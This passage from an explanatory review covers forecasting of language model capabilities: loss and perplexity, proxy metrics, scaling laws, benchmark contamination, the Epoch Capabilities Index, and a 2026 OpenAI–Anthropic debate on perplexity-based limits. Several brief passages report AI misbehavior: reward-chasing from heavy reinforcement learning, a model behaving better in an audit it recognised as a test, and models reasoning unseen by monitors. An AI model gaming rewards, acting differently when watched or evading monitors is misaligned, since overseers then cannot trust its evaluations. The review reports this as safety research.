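The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared one loss with another, while Tay and colleagues measured accuracy after a further stage of training. Tay and colleagues also included more unusual designs, such as networks with no attention. A design that predicts text well may still adapt poorly to a new task.

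In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained models on simplified artificial languages, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Models that had all reached this minimum still performed differently on downstream tasks. Performance differed when the researchers kept training after the loss had stopped falling, used a larger model, or used a different training algorithm.

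Among these models, the better ones tended to be at flatter points, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little. Springer and colleagues' over-trained models, which were more sensitive to such changes, point to a similar property. A model's loss does not measure how much the loss would rise if its parameters changed slightly.

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that equal loss does not guarantee equal performance. The size of the differences they found means little, though, because their models filled in missing words in artificial text, and real models never reach the minimum possible loss.

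### A few tokens out of a thousand

Equal loss can hide unequal ability for a simpler reason too. Loss is an average over every token in a text, most of which have little to do with any particular task. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens, and only 10 of them are the results of calculations:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each calculated token | 50% | 10% |
| Typical probability of each other token | 13.5% | 13.8% |
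| Average loss | 1.987 | 1.987 |
| Chance of getting three calculations right | 12.5% | 0.1% |

Model B is much worse than model A at arithmetic, but it has the same perplexity because it is very slightly better at everything else. On a test that requires three correct calculations in a row, A would succeed 125 times as often.

The two abilities usually improve together, because a larger model trained on more of the same text gets better at predicting nearly all kinds of token. Loss therefore predicts benchmark accuracy well within one model family. The link weakens when a developer changes the data mixture, as Chen and colleagues found with code.

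### Measures based on expert solutions

If the average hides the important tokens, a forecaster could look at those tokens directly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give each model a worked solution to a problem, instead of asking it to solve the problem, and examine its predictions for every token. The solutions came from three strong open-weight models, and they used the last 1,000 tokens of each solution.

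They calculated ten statistics at each token. Besides the loss, these included whether the model's first choice matched the expert's token, where that token ranked, and how widely the model spread its probability. Eight weighting schemes then gave more or less influence to different tokens, which made 80 measures in all. Each is a weighted average:

measure = (sum of weight × statistic) / (sum of weights)

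Suppose the model's first choice matches the expert on four common words but not on a rare one. If all five words have equal weight, the model scores 80%. If the rare word has six times the weight of each common one, the model scores 40%.

Patel and colleagues used the measures to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The table gives the average rank correlation with accuracy on tests not used to choose the measure.

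| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| Loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 measures | 0.81 |

Surprisingly, the loss in the second row ranked the models no better than loss on web text did, even though it comes from text about the right problems. Choosing more relevant text is therefore not enough by itself to improve the ranking. The single measure the selection procedure picked most often was the share of tokens on which the model's top-ranked token matched the expert's, with extra weight on rare tokens.

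The comparison between 0.81 and 0.36 is somewhat unfair, because Patel and colleagues fitted the combinations, but not the loss, to the accuracies of many of the same models on four of the six benchmarks. The 0.54 for a single measure is a fairer comparison, though they also used benchmark scores to choose that measure. All 18 models had also had further training in reasoning, which can change their loss on web text. The 0.36 therefore doesn't show how well the models' loss before that training would have ranked them.

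Patel and colleagues also report that their measures ranked the 25 corpora in Magnusson and colleagues' testbed as well as direct benchmark tests of small models did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute. When they forecast accuracy later in a training run, across an 18-fold increase in compute, their errors were about half those of the alternatives.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

The dispute of late 2026 concerns much larger models. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards.

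Pachocki published the log-perplexity (the loss) of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onward. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who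 would check that developers kept to it.

Perplexity sums up many abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does. A developer can also measure it before a model's later training, and a sharp fall might be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

That last advantage depends on knowing which abilities appear at which perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports an objection from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's curve. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 has the same problem, because it became visible only after models had crossed it.

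### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. His main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This stage can raise benchmark scores a great deal, but pretraining loss is fixed before it starts.

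The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
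| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
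| Anthropic | Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

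Other comparisons in the same table support Pachocki. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher, and OpenAI trained neither model to reason at length before answering. Among the seven Anthropic models from Fable 5 onwards, models with lower loss score higher, except that the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Later models probably also had better reinforcement learning, so these seven can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

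The two companies' losses are on different scales. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are only three points apart on the index, but one has a loss of 0.237 and the other 0.761. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and a comparison across developers would need the same text and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The index scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

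Neither side argues that training compute is a better measure than loss. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan says that better algorithms have made compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss. A scaling law in compute, fitted to one training recipe, therefore goes out of date as recipes improve.

### How fast scores rise at a fixed perplexity

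Single pairs of models can't show how much progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a straight-line formula:

capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Perplexity is measured on the base model, before any later training, in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The formula explains 90% of the variation in the index. The constant c is 6.9 points per year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models with equal perplexity are released a year apart, the newer one should score about 7 points higher. That rate is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the period.

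If frontier models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, since developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov doesn't claim that the result carries over to frontier models, and there is some reason to doubt it. From June 2024 to February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points at a constant loss, or about 16 points a year. Progress may have been unusually fast in that period because it included the shift to models that reason before answering.

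The mismatch has reversed since early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The capability index did not accelerate nearly as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in points.

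Part of the acceleration could come from the test text. OpenAI used code, and recent models may have trained on more of it, which would lower their loss on code more than their general ability warrants. Ivanov's open-weight models gave about the same result on web text, code and miscellaneous text, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another hypothesis from METR, that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while many benchmarks let a model write a long chain of reasoning, and a model could improve faster at single predictions than at long reasoning.

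### What a limit would reward

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their models' loss look worse. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal that competes with text prediction, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weaker on benchmarks would require either selling a worse product or cheating deliberately. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

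He also argues that a cap would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same later training and scored their misbehavior in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could have improved its behavior during the audit.

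OpenAI worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allowed other measurements alongside loss, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

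## Trends across models from many developers

Most of the forecasts described so far came from teams that trained their own small models with a single recipe. Few researchers can afford to do that, and the resulting formula may not apply to other recipes. Hundreds of finished models are publicly available, but they differ in data, architecture and later training, so size and compute predict their scores much less accurately.

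Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used published BIG-Bench results to predict scores for new combinations of model family, size, task and number of worked examples. They also found a set of tasks one third the size of BIG-Bench Hard that was as informative about new model families, which suggests that scores on different tasks carry much of the same information about a model. Owen (2024) pooled public models from different families and fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark performance against training compute. These pooled curves do not account for developers getting different performance from the same amount of compute.

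### A capability measure built from benchmark scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of capability calculated from models' benchmark scores. It starts with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on several common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum, or component, is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Together the three account for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model's scores almost as well as the full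 row.

Within a family, each component S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. For the first component, the line explains over 90% of the variation within each family. The last step converts the three components into accuracy on the task to be forecast:

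accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

σ is the logistic function, and the constants β and α are the same for every family.

An invented one-component example shows why this helps. Suppose family A has S = log₁₀C − 22, family B has S = log₁₀C − 21, and accuracy is σ(3S − 3).

| Compute | Family A: S | Family A: accuracy | Family B: S | Family B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | −1 | 0.2% | 0 | 4.7% |
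| 10^22 | 0 | 4.7% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 10^23 | 1 | 50.0% | 2 | 95.3% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 95.3% | 3 | 99.8% |

The two families form separate curves when plotted against compute, but all eight models lie on one curve when plotted against S. The performance of family B's model at 10^22 operations therefore predicts that of family A's model at 10^23.

The method alone cannot forecast a new model's performance before training, because placing the model on the curve requires its scores on the ordinary benchmarks. A developer would first have to extrapolate S from compute within its own model family, usually using three to five models.

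### Emergent tasks and agent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and forecast the results of the other 30.

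For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the 47 models already scored close to 100%. Even the original limit was only about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, so models needed much less compute to learn arithmetic than when jumps in accuracy were first reported. They also left GSM8K out of the capability measure because its word problems require the same arithmetic.

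On all four tasks, accuracy followed a smooth S-curve, and the forecasts were far more accurate than those made from training compute. Ruan and colleagues could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply. One reason is that their dozens of models, drawn from many families, are more closely spaced than Wei and colleagues' models.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented fitted curves in May 2024, which were checked four months later against 20 newly released models. The paper reports that the forecasts held, even for Llama 3.1-405B, which used about 450 times as much training compute as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the strongest models, though, arithmetic was an easy test of the forecasts, because much weaker models already had nearly perfect scores.

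Ruan and colleagues also forecast results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model must take a series of actions. Their method doesn't require knowing a model's training compute, which the developers of several of the models had not disclosed. The researchers held out the top tenth of the models on each benchmark and predicted their scores from models that did at least 10% worse. The predictions were close, but there were only three of them (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, GPT-4 alone on the other), too few to establish how reliable such forecasts are. HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasting formulas, which suggests that programming ability mattered a lot on these tasks.

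Wei and colleagues also gave chain-of-thought prompting as an example of something that works only in large models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to scores with chain-of-thought prompts. Using data from only the weaker models, they predicted fairly accurately how much the stronger ones would gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

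### The best score for a given amount of compute

A developer with a fixed budget may care less about the average result than about what a good team could achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this using about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly of openly available models, and new tests of about 2,400 models. Most of these models had further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning.

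They fit a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute:

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀C)

Here y₀ is the score at very low compute, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and b can't be negative, so the curve never falls. Fitting the 98th percentile requires counting a model above the curve 49 times as much as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models lie above it. The 98th percentile is less sensitive to a few outliers than the maximum is.

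The table gives the attainable scores at 10^24 operations and whether the curve moved as new models came out.

| Benchmark | Subject | Attainable score | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Moved up somewhat at first |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 53.9% | Moved up |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
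| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |

To judge stability, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it, which should have been 98%. On the four stable benchmarks, the share was within 2 points of that. This is a fairly loose standard, because at 96%, 4% of models beat the curve instead of the expected 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the curve's average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

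Zhang and colleagues also tested some models themselves. These are a harder check on the curves fitted to the leaderboard, since some came out as late as March 2026. The best of these models mostly scored below the curves, with the main exceptions again on MATH.

On MATH, the curve rose mostly at high compute. Yet when Zhang and colleagues used parameter count and release date instead, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Heavy over-training of the best small models could explain both findings. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, which makes it a high-compute model. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the attainable score at that size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

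These curves help in setting a budget, but they don't predict any particular model's score, and most models score well below them. A better training recipe could also raise the attainable score at the same compute, as seems to have happened in mathematics.

### Newer models have practised for the tests

Newer models might do better because developers have learned to get more out of each unit of compute, or because they train on more material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, a study of 56 base models. This is the published version of the fine-tuning study mentioned in the discussion of jumps under continuous scoring.

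By "training on the test task" they don't mean leaking the test questions. A developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023, using the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

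where r is chance accuracy, c is the logarithm of the compute at which accuracy starts to rise, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The constant θ is then the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. They also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning only some copies of the older models on this material. This created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points between models of the same generation, which disappeared after further fine-tuning of both groups.

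Much of newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the answer format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when testers scored the text of each answer. When the same questions required an answer letter, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. These gaps were no longer significant after models were trained on MMLU-style questions, even though that training included no special preparation for HellaSwag. Because the gaps depend on the format, memorized test questions can't easily explain them.

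The practice also changed the amount of compute at which accuracy on MMLU jumped. For the older models, the table lists the compute at which accuracy began to rise and the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line in log compute explains.

| Practice questions | Accuracy begins to rise at | Explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 | 80% |
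| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 | 95% |

After training on 64,000 questions, accuracy began to rise at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rather than the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Without this training, switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump, which agrees with Du and colleagues' result. A straight line fits better after the training partly because the flat stretch is almost outside the measured range, so a jump may still exist among smaller models.

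Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models mostly scored higher at equal compute because they were better prepared for the benchmarks, not because they were more capable. This is convincing for MMLU, but for GSM8K it depends on what the reader wants to know. Training on hundreds of thousands of worked problems teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format, and that helps users who need mathematics, whichever stage of training it came from. The study also predates most models that use reinforcement learning to reason at length, so it can't explain their gains.

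### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the kind of statistical model described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

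score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability (not its compute), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that chance-level accuracy becomes zero.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores would therefore look much more like a sudden jump, even if capability rose at a constant rate.

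Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope in a single fit. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about model size, compute or release date, so any relationship between these and the index comes from the benchmark results.

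### Size within and between families

The number of parameters still ranks most models correctly within a family, but it is a poor way to rank models from different developers or years. These are some of the scores in Epoch AI's data from September 2026:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 98.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 113.6 |
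| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 111.7 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 111.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | About 20 billion | 136.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 145.0 |

In the Llama 2 family, a tenfold increase in parameters added 15 points. Yet Mistral 7B matched Falcon-180B, which came out three weeks earlier and was about 26 times as large. Scores for models of that age are uncertain by around 6 to 8 points either way, but the difference in size would predict a much larger gap than that. The Qwen model scores 16 points higher than Llama 3.1-405B with less than a tenth of the parameters.

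More training text explains some of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, and that the two used similar amounts of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning and reasoning during the test also contribute. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B with the same number of parameters, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The reasoning version scores 144.8 and the other 139.0. Perplexity also doesn't capture gains of this kind, as the OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the previous section showed.

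### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that had the highest score when they came out. This record rose by 6 points a year among earlier models without reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data going back to 2021, placed the change in April 2024 and estimated about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The date of the change is therefore uncertain, but in both analyses the rate roughly doubled.

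The trend through June 2026, extended to 12 November, predicts a record score of 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score is 6 points above the prediction and close to the top of the interval, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days.

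One result near the edge of a 90% interval would be unremarkable, and two are too few to establish a faster trend. Record scores also rise in steps. From 9 June until at least the middle of August, no model beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5, while the trend line rose to 164.5, so someone checking in August might have concluded that progress was slowing.

A high index score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

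### A trend over time and a law in model size

A scaling law estimates what a larger model would score if the developer kept the same recipe. A trend over time estimates what the best model will score at some date, whatever its size and whoever builds it. The 14 points a year combine the growth in training compute with improvements in everything else:

points per year = (points per tenfold compute) × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute) + other gains

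Suppose that the record score rises 14 points a year, that ten times the compute adds 12 points, and that the leading developers use four times as much compute each year. Growth in compute then contributes 12 × log₁₀ 4, or about 7.2 points a year, and better data, algorithms, reinforcement learning and reasoning contribute the other 6.8. If a chip shortage stopped the growth in compute, progress would drop to 6.8 points a year, even though the scaling law hadn't changed. A forecaster who extended the old trend would overestimate the record by about 7 points after one year. If developers instead ran out of the other improvements, the scaling law would still hold, but the record would rise by only 7.2 points a year.

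Dividing the real 14 points this way requires knowing how much compute the leading models used. Epoch AI has pointed out that these figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones.
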